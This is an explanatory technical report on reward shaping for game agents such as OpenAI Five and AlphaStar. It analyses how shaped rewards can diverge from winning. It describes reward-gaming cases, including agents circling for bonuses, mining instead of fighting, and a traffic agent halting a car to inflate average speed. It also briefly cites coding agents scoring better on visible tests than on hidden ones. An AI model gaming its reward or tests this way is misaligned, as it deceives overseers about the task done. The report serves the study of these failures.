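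| Extra reward | Return for going straight to Goal | Return for circling between Start and Bridge forever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.5 for every arrival at Bridge | 1.31 | 2.63 |
| Potential of 0.5 at Bridge, 0 elsewhere | 0.81 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, the agent does best by never reaching Goal. It collects 0.5 on every second step, for a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9²), or about 2.63. With the potential-based version, arriving at Bridge gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Leaving one step later gives −0.5, which discounts to −0.45, so each round trip adds up to zero.

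The designer could instead give the bonus only once. The agent would then stop circling, but the bonus could still affect its choice of route. Suppose a shortcut leads from Start straight to Gate. Without any bonus, the shortcut is worth 0.9 and the route over Bridge is worth 0.81. A single bonus of 0.5 raises the Bridge route to 1.31, so the agent takes it instead. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) likewise notes that one-time milestone bonuses cannot accumulate but can still change which path an agent prefers.

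Circling has happened in practice. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent in 1998 to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

### Several agents at once

The original theorem applies to a single agent in an environment with fixed rules, but in StarCraft II and Dota 2 the best policy depends on the opponents' policies. The usual substitute for a best policy is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

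According to Grześ, two groups extended the theorem to games with multiple agents. Devlin and Kudenko showed that potential-based shaping preserves a game's Nash equilibria when all agents share a potential function. Lu and colleagues showed that it also preserves them when each agent has its own potential function, and that no other form of shaping is guaranteed to do so in every game.

The condition on the last state still applies. In an example from Grześ, two agents play a short game and receive the same reward. The first agent can choose a safe path worth 9. Otherwise, each agent chooses one of two actions, and they receive 10 if their choices match and −10 if they differ. No equilibrium ends in a mismatch, because the first agent could always do better. But if the designer gives the mismatch's final state a large positive potential, a new equilibrium ends there. Without discounting,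 a potential of 25 is enough, because it raises the value of the mismatch from −10 to 15.

Preserving the equilibria does not determine which one the agents will reach. The original game has one equilibrium worth 10 and another worth 9. Both remain equilibria under correct shaping, so agents could still settle on the worse one.

Subtracting the enemy team's average reward, as OpenAI did, gives a weaker guarantee. It rules out a truce that rewards both teams, but it does not ensure that the team with more reward wins. Chess would also be zero-sum if players gained points for capturing pieces and lost points for losing them, but a player might then take a queen instead of giving checkmate.

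### How OpenAI Five's reward breaks the conditions

Berner and colleagues write that they modelled their reward "loosely after potential-based shaping functions" and that the guarantees do not apply. They do not explain why, so the reasons below are this report's analysis of their published formula.

**The missing discount factor.** OpenAI rewarded the increase in a score from one step to the next, which is Φ(s′) − Φ(s) without the γ. This can be split into two parts:

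$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \left[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\right] + (1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$$

The part in brackets is potential-based. The rest gives the agent a small reward at every step for being in a high-scoring state. In the four-place world, a potential of 5 at Bridge without the γ would bring back the circling. Arriving adds 5 and leaving subtracts 4.5 after discounting, so the agent gains 0.5 on every round trip, as it did with the original bonus.

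In OpenAI Five's final setting, 1 − γ was only about 0.00016, but the agent received that fraction of its lead's value as a reward 7.5 times a second. If a team held a lead for 840 seconds, the discounted rewards would add up to about 63 per cent of the lead's value in the score. The agent therefore had a reason to gain a lead early and keep it, even if a later lead would have been as useful for winning.

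**The game clock.** OpenAI multiplied all rewards except the win by a factor that fell by 40 per cent every ten minutes. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of shaping rewards that change during training, describes Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 proof that potentials can change over time without changing the best policy. For the intermediate terms to cancel, each step must subtract the old potential of the state the agent leaves and add the new potential of the state it enters. OpenAI instead applied a single factor to the difference, so a late loss did not fully cancel an equal early gain.

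Suppose each hero on a team gets 1,000 gold ahead of the enemy average at minute 10, and the enemy catches up at minute 20. Each hero receives 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 in reward for gaining the lead. Losing it subtracts 6 × 0.36 = 2.16, or about 1.06 when discounted to minute 10 with the final horizon of 840 seconds. The teams are level again, but each hero has a net reward of about 2.5, which is slightly more than the value at minute 10 of a win at minute 20.

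Heroes kept the reward for gold they later lost, so a hero could earn 300 gold, lose it, earn it again, and be rewarded twice. Subtracting the enemy's average reward corrects for what the enemy earns, but not for gold the hero loses.

A designer could make gold fit the theorem by basing the potential on all the gold a hero has earned so far, because a running total can be part of the state. But the potential would have to fall to zero when the game ends, so the agent would lose all the reward it had received for gold. Ignoring the game clock, a winning team with a lead of 5,000 gold per hero would lose 30 in reward per hero at the last step and receive 5 for the win. This loss would only cancel reward the agent had already received during the game, even though it looks like a punishment for winning.

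OpenAI Five's reward did not subtract the agent's leftover score at the end of the game. Each tower or barracks could be destroyed only once, so the agent could not collect those rewards repeatedly. But like the one-time bonus at Bridge, they could still lead the agent to take a detour.

For example, suppose a team could attack the enemy's ancient at minute 30, but an undefended barracks stands nearby. Destroying the barracks gives each hero a reward of about 1.3. Winning instead of losing is worth about 12.2, including the reward for the health of the two ancients. Even if destroying the barracks did nothing to help the team win, the agent would maximize its expected reward by destroying it first, as long as this raised the risk of losing by less than about 11 percentage points. This calculation ignores the short delay, and in a real game destroying the barracks would usually help.

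If every hero's score were a proper potential, the subtraction and team spirit would cause no problem, because any weighted combination of the scores would also be a potential, and Lu and colleagues' result allows each hero to have a different one. But the scores broke the conditions in other ways, so a team spirit below 1 gave the five heroes different goals. With team spirit (τ) at 0.3, a hero earned about 13 times as much reward by taking a last hit as by leaving it to a teammate, even if the teammate needed the gold more.

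### Which parts came close

The signals differ in how far they are from a potential.

| Signals | How the score depends on the game | Main departure |
|---|---|---|
| Health and mana | On the current state | Discount and clock; a small leftover at the end |
| Buildings and the ancient's health | On the current state | Discount and clock; a large leftover at the end |
| Gold and experience gained | On a running total | The agent never pays the total back |
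| Last hits, denies, kills, deaths, couriers and the Aegis | On a running count | The agent never pays the total back |
| Lane assignment | On time spent in the wrong lane | The penalty grows with every second |

The health reward comes closest to proper shaping. A hero that drops from full health to half near the start of the game loses about 0.56 in reward and regains most of it by healing. If healing takes a minute, discounting and the reward's decline over game time leave a net loss of about 0.06. With proper shaping, the loss and the gain would cancel exactly. The health reward left over at the end of the game is also small, since by minute 40 a hero's full health is worth only 0.26, compared with 5 for the win.

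The lane penalty is furthest from a potential, because it charges the agent for remaining in a state and not for moving between states.

Correcting all of these signals would still not have made OpenAI Five maximise its chance of winning, because the theorem preserves the best policy for the original discounted reward. Suppose the agent can force a decisive fight with a 70 per cent chance of winning, or wait ten minutes for one with an 85 per cent chance. If a win is worth 5 and a loss −5, fighting now is worth 2.0. Waiting is worth 3.5, but discounting reduces that to about 1.7, so the agent fights now. AlphaStar did not have this bias, because its reward for the result was undiscounted.

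### AlphaStar's additions

AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards have no discount or game clock, so they avoid two of OpenAI Five's problems. If DeepMind penalised the agent only when its distance from the human build order increased, and rewarded it when the distance decreased, the pseudo-reward would be the change in a potential equal to minus the distance.

But it would still break the condition on the last state. The agent starts with nothing built, so its distance from a build order of 20 items is 20. An agent that matches the human exactly ends at a distance of 0 and gains 20 points before weighting, while one that finishes with 12 differences gains 8. To satisfy the theorem, the designer would have to subtract these points at the end of the game.

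Full repayment would have defeated part of the pseudo-reward's purpose, since Vinyals and colleagues wanted to keep a wide variety of human strategies throughout training. An agent told to follow an inferior strategy would have had no lasting incentive to do so, and training would have pushed it towards whatever won most. DeepMind's pseudo-reward was meant to change the best policy in the games where it applied.

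If the program penalised the current distance at every step, as Liu's account suggests, the pseudo-reward was even further from a potential. The total penalty would depend on the length of the game, so an agent that had strayed from its build order would incur a smaller penalty by ending the game quickly, even by losing. Whether this ever outweighed the reward lost in a defeat depends on how the two were weighted.

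The KL penalty, which applied even in games without pseudo-rewards, depends on the probabilities of the agent's actions and not on the states it moves between, so the theorem does not cover it. Its effect is easiest to calculate for a single decision. If the penalty has weight $c$ and action $a$ has advantage $A(a)$, the best trade-off between the two is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{human}}(a)\,e^{A(a)/c}$$

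Suppose the agent has two options, one of which is an attack that the imitation network would choose 0.1 per cent of the time. The attack raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.10 in expected reward. With a penalty weight $c$ of 0.01, the best policy under the penalty attacks 96 per cent of the time. With $c$ at 0.05, it attacks less than 1 per cent of the time, although attacking is still the better move. The penalty leaves the best policy unchanged only if people already play it, or if $c$ falls to zero.

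In principle, human advice about actions can be added as reward without changing the best policy. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes a version of potential-based shaping in which the potential depends on both the state and the action. The agent has to correct for the potential whenever it chooses an action, by adding it back to its value estimates. AlphaStar's penalty has no equivalent correction. Such schemes are also easy to get wrong. A method published in 2015 was meant to turn any extra reward into a potential of this kind, but *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that later work showed it could change the best policy.

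### What the theorem does not promise

Potential-based shaping does not necessarily make learning faster. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that it has the same effect as changing an agent's initial estimates. Wiewiora compared two agents that used Q-learning, which estimates the return for every action in every state. One received potential-based rewards. The other received none, but its initial estimates were higher by Φ(s). Given the same experience, both agents changed their estimates by the same amount at every step. They also chose actions with the same probabilities, as long as those probabilities depended only on the differences between the estimates in a state.

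The same algebra applies to the step-by-step advantage estimates of an actor-critic method like OpenAI Five's. If the shaped agent's value estimate is $V - \Phi$, then

$$r + \left[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\right] + \gamma\left[V(s') - \Phi(s')\right] - \left[V(s) - \Phi(s)\right] = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The potentials cancel, leaving the signal that an agent without extra reward would get from the value estimate $V$. A shaped agent whose estimates start at zero therefore behaves like an unshaped agent whose estimates start at Φ. In Dota 2, such an agent could learn from every segment of a game from the first day, because it would start with a rough estimate of which situations were promising.

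How much this helps depends on how good the guess is. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. The best achievable return would then be zero from every state, which would make the agent's remaining task easy. But a designer who already knew that function would have little need to train an agent. A poor guess can do harm, and Wiewiora warns that if the initial estimates are too low, an agent may take exponentially long to find the goal even once.

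Neural networks add complications that the theorem leaves out. Adding the same constant to the potential of every state that does not end the episode should not change the best policy. But Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this shift measurably improved learning. Two rewards with the same best policy can therefore produce different agents after the same amount of training. This matters for OpenAI Five and AlphaStar because neither had reached a provably optimal policy when training stopped.

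Only a few results show when shaping reduces the experience an agent needs. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 analysis by Laud and DeJong based on the number of decisions between an action and the next informative reward. If shaping makes this number small, learning time depends on the size of a critical part of the task rather than the whole task. In 2022, Gupta and colleagues proved that certain shaped rewards reduce the number of samples an agent needs when it also seeks out unfamiliar states.

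The thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) calculates how much extra reward can reduce the number of samples an agent needs in a simple task whose size depends on two numbers, $n_1$ and $n_2$. With only the original reward, the agent needs at least $2^{n_1} - 1$ samples on average. An exploration bonus reduces this to $n_1(n_1+n_2+2)$, and combining the bonus with a shaping reward reduces it to at most $n_1+n_2+2$. If both numbers are 20, the agent needs more than a million samples with the original reward, 840 with the bonus, and at most 42 with both additions. With the shaping reward alone, the agent found the best policy as soon as it had succeeded once, but it still had to reach that first success. The task is far simpler than Dota 2 or StarCraft II, so these figures show only how large the reduction can be.

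*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) gives up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning. It considers tasks in which only reaching a goal earns reward. If the potential is zero in every final state, all episodes that miss the goal from a given start have the same return, however close the agent came. The paper therefore drops this condition, accepting that the best policy might change.

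OpenAI's reward made a similar trade-off. With a proper potential, a beginner agent that lost every game would have received the same total reward for a close defeat as for a heavy one, apart from discounting. OpenAI's reward gave it more for the close defeat. Berner and colleagues report no experiment with a version that met the theorem's conditions, so it is not known how much slower training would have been with the guarantee.

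## Where did the agents pursue the reward instead of the win?

Berner and colleagues report no clear case in which OpenAI Five gave up a win to collect more reward. They describe several episodes in which training went wrong, but only one shows a measured gap between reward and winning. The clearest StarCraft II example comes from much weaker agents, which DeepMind trained on the game's running score in 2017.

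Comparing an agent's reward with its win rate helps distinguish reward gaming from other failures. The agent is gaming its reward if the reward rises while the win rate stalls or falls, whereas a fall in both means something has gone wrong with learning. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a stricter definition, which requires that optimising the proxy lowers performance on the true objective. None of the published episodes from OpenAI Five clearly meets this definition.

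### Five heroes in one lane

At one stage, OpenAI's heroes began to stay together in a single lane and fight anyone who approached. Berner and colleagues explain that this brought more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team gave up the resources in the other lanes.

The heroes had reached a *local optimum*, a policy that gets worse with any small change even though a very different policy would be better. If one hero leaves the group, the other four may have to fight five enemies, and the hero who left may run into all five alone. In self-play the enemies usually stay grouped too, so spreading out may help only once several heroes do it together.

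The agents therefore earned less reward over a whole game than they could have, and probably won less often too. Because they failed to maximise the reward, their play does not show that the reward favoured the wrong behaviour.

A short horizon could make this distinction harder to draw. Suppose a hero that groups gains 1 point of reward a minute for the first two minutes and loses half a point a minute for the next 20. With a horizon of 60 seconds, as at the start of OpenAI Five's training, grouping is worth about +0.8 in discounted reward at the start of the game, so an agent maximizing that reward would be right to group. With the final horizon of 840 seconds, grouping is worth about −2.75. Berner and colleagues do not say which horizon the agents had when they developed the habit.

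OpenAI responded with the lane assignments and the penalty for leaving them. In a later ablation, Berner and colleagues trained agents with and without the assignments and concluded that the assignments "actually provided little benefit" and may not have been necessary. They do not report whether the agents without assignments still grouped in one lane. Those agents may have grouped at first and later stopped, or other changes to the training may already have removed the problem.

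The early agents erred by grouping all the time, but grouping is not always a mistake. In its June 2018 announcement, OpenAI listed the "5-hero push", a joint attack along one lane, among the high-level strategies its agents learned with further training.

### A better agent with the same reward

An OpenAI researcher accidentally found the best evidence of a gap between reward and winning. While debugging a failed change to the network, the researcher replaced 128 of its learned parameters with zeros. The altered agent won about 55 per cent of its games against the original, yet its shaped reward was about the same. Berner and colleagues believe this is why training never found the improvement.

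The 128 parameters were left over from OpenAI's brief experiment with random team spirit. After the experiment ended, they supplied the same constant input in every situation. The network could have cancelled this input by adjusting other parameters, so its design did not prevent it from playing the better way. When the researchers changed the 128 parameters in other, random directions, the agent always got worse, and they do not know why setting them to zero improved it.

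Some of the improvement should have shown up in the reward for winning. A win earns each hero 5 and a loss −5, so a rise in the win rate from 50 to 55 per cent adds 0.5 to each hero's expected reward per game. Either the agent lost a similar amount on gold, towers and the other signals, or 0.5 was too small to stand out among them. Berner and colleagues don't give the reward figures needed to tell which. In either case, the reward provided little signal for training to favour the better agent.

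Two versions of the agent earned similar rewards, so comparing their rewards did not reveal which one won more often. This problem differs from reward gaming, because the original agent gained nothing by playing worse.

The improvement was also small. A 55 per cent win rate corresponds to a lead of about 1.2 points on OpenAI's TrueSkill scale, less than the typical 2-point difference between identical small training runs. But the shaped reward may have harmed performance by more than this. A researcher found one useful change by accident in a network of about 159 million parameters, and Berner and colleagues describe no systematic search for others.

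### Signs in the playing style

Berner and colleagues say that OpenAI Five's style of play is hard to analyse rigorously and "is likely influenced by our shaped reward function". They do not connect any particular habit to a particular reward.

Early in training, the agent preferred large group fights to building up resources. It could win in under 20 minutes if it gained an early advantage, but if it fell behind, it had no way to recover and often lost after more than 45 minutes.

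OpenAI Five's matches in August 2018 roughly fit this description. Its three wins lasted 17 to 25 minutes, and its five losses lasted 36 to 52. It showed that it could also win long games in October, when it beat the professional Team Lithium in two games of more than 48 minutes each. The comparison is rough because the human teams surrendered in all three of the short games, and a team that relies on an early advantage will naturally lose its longer games.

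The reward may have encouraged this style. The clock adjustment made early gains more valuable than late ones, and in the version that OpenAI described in June 2018 it also reduced the reward for a late win. But fighting may also be easier for a beginner to learn than an economic plan that takes half an hour to produce results, and the games would look the same under either explanation.

OpenAI Five's use of gold suggests that it pursued both the reward and the win. In June 2018, OpenAI reported that the agent gave much more gold and experience than people would to support heroes, who usually have the lowest priority for a team's resources. The reward for gold was the same for every hero, so it gave the team no direct reason to favour the heroes who could use gold best. Yet as training continued, the agent began to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes, as human teams do. With a team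 spirit of 1, where heroes share rewards equally, moving 100 gold from one hero to another leaves the team's gold reward unchanged. The agent must therefore have learned to concentrate gold because of what it made possible later, such as winning fights, destroying buildings and perhaps winning the game.

Other differences from human play are weaker evidence of bias. The final agent used up items, and used abilities that take a long time to recharge, more readily than people do. The reward penalized using mana but not waiting for an ability to recharge, which may have made the agent less inclined to save abilities. But people may also save them for too long. The agent attacked with badly wounded heroes more often than cautious human players would, and Berner and colleagues thought it judged those risks very precisely.

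### Two training failures that were not reward gaming

Divine Rapier is a powerful item that falls to the ground when its owner dies, and either team can then pick it up. During Rerun, Berner and colleagues noticed that reward and TrueSkill both fell as the agents began to use the item. When the researchers repeated the experiment without it, TrueSkill continued to improve.

Berner and colleagues suspect that the agents' problem with Divine Rapier came from variance, not from exploiting the reward. The enemy can gain the item after a single death, so similar positions can lead to very different rewards. This makes it harder to learn a reliable value function, and without one the algorithm credits the wrong actions. If the agents had been exploiting the reward, it would have stayed high while their skill fell.

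The original OpenAI Five did not have this problem. Berner and colleagues suggest this is because they didn't add Divine Rapier until November 2018, after they had raised team spirit to 1. Sharing reward among the heroes reduces the noise that each hero's own luck adds to its reward, but it doesn't help when the enemy picks up the item. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers report no test that changed team spirit alone.

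The agent beat amateur teams despite the bug in its reward that penalised heroes for reaching level 25, but how much that proves depends on how often the penalty applied. Heroes normally reach that level only late in a long game. OpenAI Five's four games at its event on 6 June 2018 lasted between 15 and 32 minutes, so the penalty may have had little chance to affect them.

In training, the same bug could have made the agent avoid gaining experience as it approached level 25, or try to finish games sooner. OpenAI does not report either behaviour.

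### Mining instead of fighting in StarCraft II

In the 2017 paper *StarCraft II*, some agents learned the full game from its result alone and others from changes in the Blizzard score. Both groups played Terran on a single map against the easiest built-in opponent, which also played Terran. Games that reached 30 minutes counted as ties.

The experiments tested three network designs, with 100 runs for each method. Each run used randomly chosen settings and lasted 600 million steps. Even the best agents won no games.

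The agents trained on the score settled on trivial strategies that kept their workers mining. Most continued the mining already under way at the start of the game and built no more units or structures.

The definition of the score helps explain this. Mining raises the score, but spending does not change it, because a worker that costs 50 minerals adds 50 to the value of the player's units. Building an army therefore adds nothing to the score, and losing it lowers the score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent scored more by hitting the same targets repeatedly than by finishing the race.

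The StarCraft II agents were not very good at raising the score either. More workers would have mined more minerals, and a new worker can earn back its cost in about a minute. But the agents updated their networks after at most 40 steps, or about 14 seconds of play, so they depended on the value function to learn of that later benefit.

A mini-game in the same paper supports this interpretation. Its reward matched its goal, which was to collect minerals and gas, yet most agents kept to the initial mining. Only the best agent learned to increase its income by building more workers, and it collected 3,978 units of resources on average, compared with 6,880 for a novice human player and 7,566 for a Grandmaster. The agents therefore played passively in the full game both because the score gave them little reason to fight and because they were stuck in a local optimum of that score.

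The agents rewarded only for results did no better at winning than those rewarded for the score. The most successful one used the Terran ability to lift buildings into the air and moved them out of the enemy's reach, which often turned a loss into a tie. This was a sensible response to its reward, since a tie is better than a loss. The experiment is therefore a clear example of a proxy favouring the wrong behaviour, but it does not show that the score made the agents win less often.

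*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* reports that Blizzard score and win rate diverged in games against level 2 of the ten-level built-in opponent. This suggests that the score may mislead when the opponent is weak, because the agent has plenty of time to collect resources before finishing the game. Against level 7, the same researchers found that rewarding only the result worked relatively poorly. AlphaStar did not train on the Blizzard score, so it was probably biased towards human openings rather than passive mining.

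### Why did OpenAI Five keep improving?

OpenAI Five continued to win more as it trained on an imperfect reward. OpenAI reported that the version that played OG in April 2019 won 99.9 per cent of its games against the version from The International in August 2018. Between the two versions, the agent's experience grew from about 10,000 to about 45,000 years of play. The comparison somewhat favours the later agent, because the older one had trained on an earlier version of the game. Still, the result makes it unlikely that further training on that reward had begun to make the agent worse.

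One explanation is that most rewarded events, such as gaining gold and destroying towers, help a team win. OpenAI's reward also included winning, unlike the Blizzard score. But OpenAI published no measurement of how closely the total reward tracked the chance of winning. The agent with the 128 zeroed parameters shows that it did not track it perfectly, even at a high level of skill.

Opponents also limit how far an agent can neglect the win. If a team keeps collecting gold when it could attack the ancient, and the enemy recovers and wins, the team loses 5 points per hero and can't earn any more because the game is over. The enemy's gains also count against the team, because the enemy's reward is subtracted from its own. A bad habit can therefore reduce the team's reward as soon as an opponent learns to exploit it.

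This protection is weaker when both teams learn from the same reward. If neither of two similar agents has learned to finish a game quickly, neither will punish the other for delaying. OpenAI Five played only a fifth of its training games against past versions, and those versions had all learned from much the same reward.

OpenAI did choose the past opponents by their results, however. Each past version $i$ had a score $q_i$, and the program selected it with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. Whenever the current agent beat that version, the program updated the score:

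$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of past versions and η is 0.01. If the current agent beats version $i$ a fraction $w$ of the time, the average change in that version's score per game is $-p_i \times w \times \eta/(Np_i) = -\eta w/N$. An opponent's score therefore falls in proportion to how often the agent beats it.

For example, suppose 1,000 past versions start with equal scores. After 200,000 games against them, a version that the agent beats half the time will be chosen as an opponent about 2.7 times as often as one it always beats. The agent therefore faced more opponents that could still beat it, however much gold it collected against them. Winning helped determine its opponents, but the agent still learned from the shaped reward in those games.

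The researchers also used match results to guide their decisions. To rate a version of the agent, OpenAI had it play 750 games against opponents of known skill, which produced a new TrueSkill rating about every two hours. The researchers adjusted training settings when progress levelled off and undid changes that did not work. If TrueSkill fell while they were gradually introducing a new feature, they went back and introduced it more slowly.

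Testing against the 83 reference opponents would have caught a change that raised reward but lowered the win rate. It would have been much less effective at catching a bias present from the start, because there was no unbiased agent for comparison. Most of the reference opponents came from OpenAI Five's own training history, so they could share its weaknesses. The matches against professionals were a more independent check, and in August 2018 they showed that the agent could still lose long games.

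No experiment has tested any of these explanations separately. Another possibility is that the agent had not trained long enough for the reward to become harmful. Berner and colleagues stopped Rerun while they still expected it to improve, so they did not see how further training would have affected it.

### What happens when training pushes a proxy harder

Experiments in other settings show that early success with a proxy reward does not guarantee that it will keep working. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood-glucose control, and in an Atari game. They then measured performance on the intended reward, mostly while increasing the size of the network.

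| Flaw in the reward | Proxies tested | Proxies where true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the right goals but weighs them wrongly | 4 | 1 |
| Replaces a goal with a different measure, or leaves one out | 4 | 3 |
| Measures the goal in only part of the environment | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five failures, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once the network was large enough. In one traffic simulation, for example, the goal was to shorten journeys, but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto a busy road, while larger ones stopped the car on the slip road so that traffic on the main road did not have to slow down. If 20 cars would average 25 metres per second with the merge, stopping one car and letting the other 19 travel at 30 raises the average to 28.5, even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

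Pan and colleagues found such failures even though the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most cases. The good correlation between gold and winning in Dota 2 is therefore not enough to explain OpenAI Five's steady progress.

Pan and colleagues also varied the length of training in the Atari game Riverraid, where the player flies a plane. In one version, the proxy reward put too little weight on flying smoothly. The true reward rose with the proxy at first, but further training reduced it. In another version, the agent earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks did better on both rewards, because a plane that survives longer passes more checkpoints, which earn points.

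OpenAI Five's reward is closest to the group of proxies with the wrong weights, since it included winning alongside other things. Only one of the four proxies in that group failed. This is mild reassurance at best, because Pan and colleagues tested few rewards, and the agents in their traffic, epidemic and glucose simulations had no rival who would benefit from their mistakes.

Training against an opponent does not prevent every exploit, though. Pan and colleagues mention a hide-and-seek experiment in which the hiders learned to run away endlessly. The seekers could not reach them, and the behaviour stopped only when the designers penalised leaving the play area.

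Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the true reward rises and then falls as an agent maximises a proxy more strongly. They built small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, gave each a randomly generated true reward, and created a series of proxies by blending that reward with a second random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points.

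A made-up Dota 2 example shows how this can happen. Suppose that an agent can choose among three ways of playing a whole game.

| Way of playing | Proxy reward | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Wander around | 0 | 10% |
| Collect gold, then attack | 8 | 80% |
| Keep collecting gold | 10 | 40% |

One method Karwowski and colleagues used makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the option's expected return under the proxy reward and α is smaller when optimisation is stronger.

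| Strength of optimisation | Average proxy reward | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None (all options equally likely) | 6.0 | 43% |
| α = 4 | 8.8 | 53% |
| α = 1 | 9.8 | 45% |
| Complete (always the highest proxy reward) | 10.0 | 40% |

At first, the agent stops wandering, which raises both its reward and its win rate. After that, it can raise its reward only by collecting more gold instead of attacking, so it wins less often. If collecting gold forever earned 7 instead of 10, stronger optimisation would lead the agent to attack, giving it an 80 per cent chance of winning. The proxy could still be wrong about many other things without lowering that chance.

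Karwowski and colleagues use geometry to explain why, in general, pursuing a proxy reward can eventually reduce the true return. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies define a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. The return is a linear function on this solid, so at least one corner is an optimal policy. If the proxy and true rewards point in broadly similar directions, increasing the proxy return usually increases the true return at first. Once the policy reaches the surface of the solid, it has to change direction, and it may end at a corner where the true return is lower than it was earlier.

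They also found that the effect was less severe in agents with short horizons. OpenAI lengthened its agent's horizon during training, which could therefore have increased the risk. But longer horizons produced more wins in OpenAI's test, so the benefits outweighed any harm within the range tested.

The 19.3 per cent figure is not an estimate for OpenAI Five. Karwowski and colleagues generated their rewards at random, whereas people who knew Dota 2 chose the rewards for OpenAI Five. The researchers also calculated policies directly in tiny environments, without the neural networks and noisy data of a full-scale training run.

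Newer research supports no general rule that optimizing a proxy reward leads to steady improvement or to eventual collapse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment on a language model in which the true reward rose and then declined as training moved the model further from its starting point. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy does not have to produce this curve. For example, a proxy that always equals the true reward plus a constant has the wrong values but still ranks outcomes perfectly. The paper also describes work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) that allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by recovery, as well as a rise followed by a decline.

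More capable agents do not always exploit their rewards more. *SpecBench* (2026) compared how AI agents that write software did on tests they could see and on hidden tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between the two, although even the strongest still had one. This contrasts with Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks often did worse on the true reward. The models in *SpecBench* were better at working out what the software was supposed to do, while OpenAI Five could learn its intended goal only from its reward and its games.

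*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that some errors in a reward slow training even though they leave the ranking of policies intact, and argues that other errors can help. To judge OpenAI's reward, we therefore have to consider what an agent can learn from it with a realistic amount of training, as well as which policy would maximise it.

### The unknown cost in final strength

No published experiment measures how much the shaped reward reduced OpenAI Five's final strength. The team trained its small agent on wins and losses alone for too short a time to find out, and it never trained two full-scale agents that differed only in their reward.

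An earlier experiment with OpenAI's one-against-one Dota 2 bot compared versions with and without a shaped reward. The best bot, which had a shaped reward, reached a TrueSkill of 90. A version rewarded only for winning or losing reached 70, about the level of semi-professionals. It learned roughly ten times more slowly, and its progress partly levelled off along the way. The shaped reward evidently did not make the best bot weaker than this version, but OpenAI does not say that the two had equal amounts of training, and the version without shaping might have improved further with more.

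At least one of the extra rewards for that bot may have been unnecessary. OpenAI had rewarded it for creep blocking, in which a hero slows its own creeps by standing in their way. Later, a team member left a two-against-two agent training during a holiday and returned to find that it had learned creep blocking without a reward for it.

Berner and colleagues at OpenAI could have tested the effect on a strong agent without starting again. They could have continued training a skilled agent, as they did to test different horizons, while gradually removing every reward except the one for winning, and compared it with an agent that kept the original reward for the same number of updates. They report no such test, so they may have been able to produce a stronger agent by the end of the project.

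## How have other game agents limited the bias?

Designers of other game agents have used match results to set the reward weights, split up the agent's value estimates, relied on human games before training for wins, and kept agents close to a trusted policy. Using match results to set the weights addresses the bias most directly, but DeepMind had to train 30 agents at once to do it. Splitting up the value estimates made one agent stronger without changing what its training maximised.

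### Letting match results choose the weights

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that DeepMind built to play Capture the Flag in Quake III Arena, a first-person shooting game. Teams of two try to take the flag from the enemy's base and carry it home, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. DeepMind gave each agent its own rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and let these rewards evolve according to which agents won.

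Training therefore had an inner and an outer goal:

$$\text{inner: } \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w(e_t)\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{outer: } \max_{w}\; P(\text{win} \mid \pi_w)$$

Here $w(e_t)$ is the agent's reward for the event at step $t$, and $\pi_w$ is the policy it learns from those rewards. Reinforcement learning optimised the inner goal. For the outer one, the program regularly compared pairs of agents by their Elo ratings. If one was clearly weaker, it copied the other's network, rewards and training settings. Each copied reward then had a 5 per cent chance of rising or falling by a fifth, and the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again. A reward had to rise four times to double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), so the rewards changed slowly.

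An agent with too large a reward for picking up flags might leave its own base undefended. It would collect plenty of reward but lose games, and its reward weights would be replaced when it copied a better agent. OpenAI Five had no such automatic check on its reward weights.

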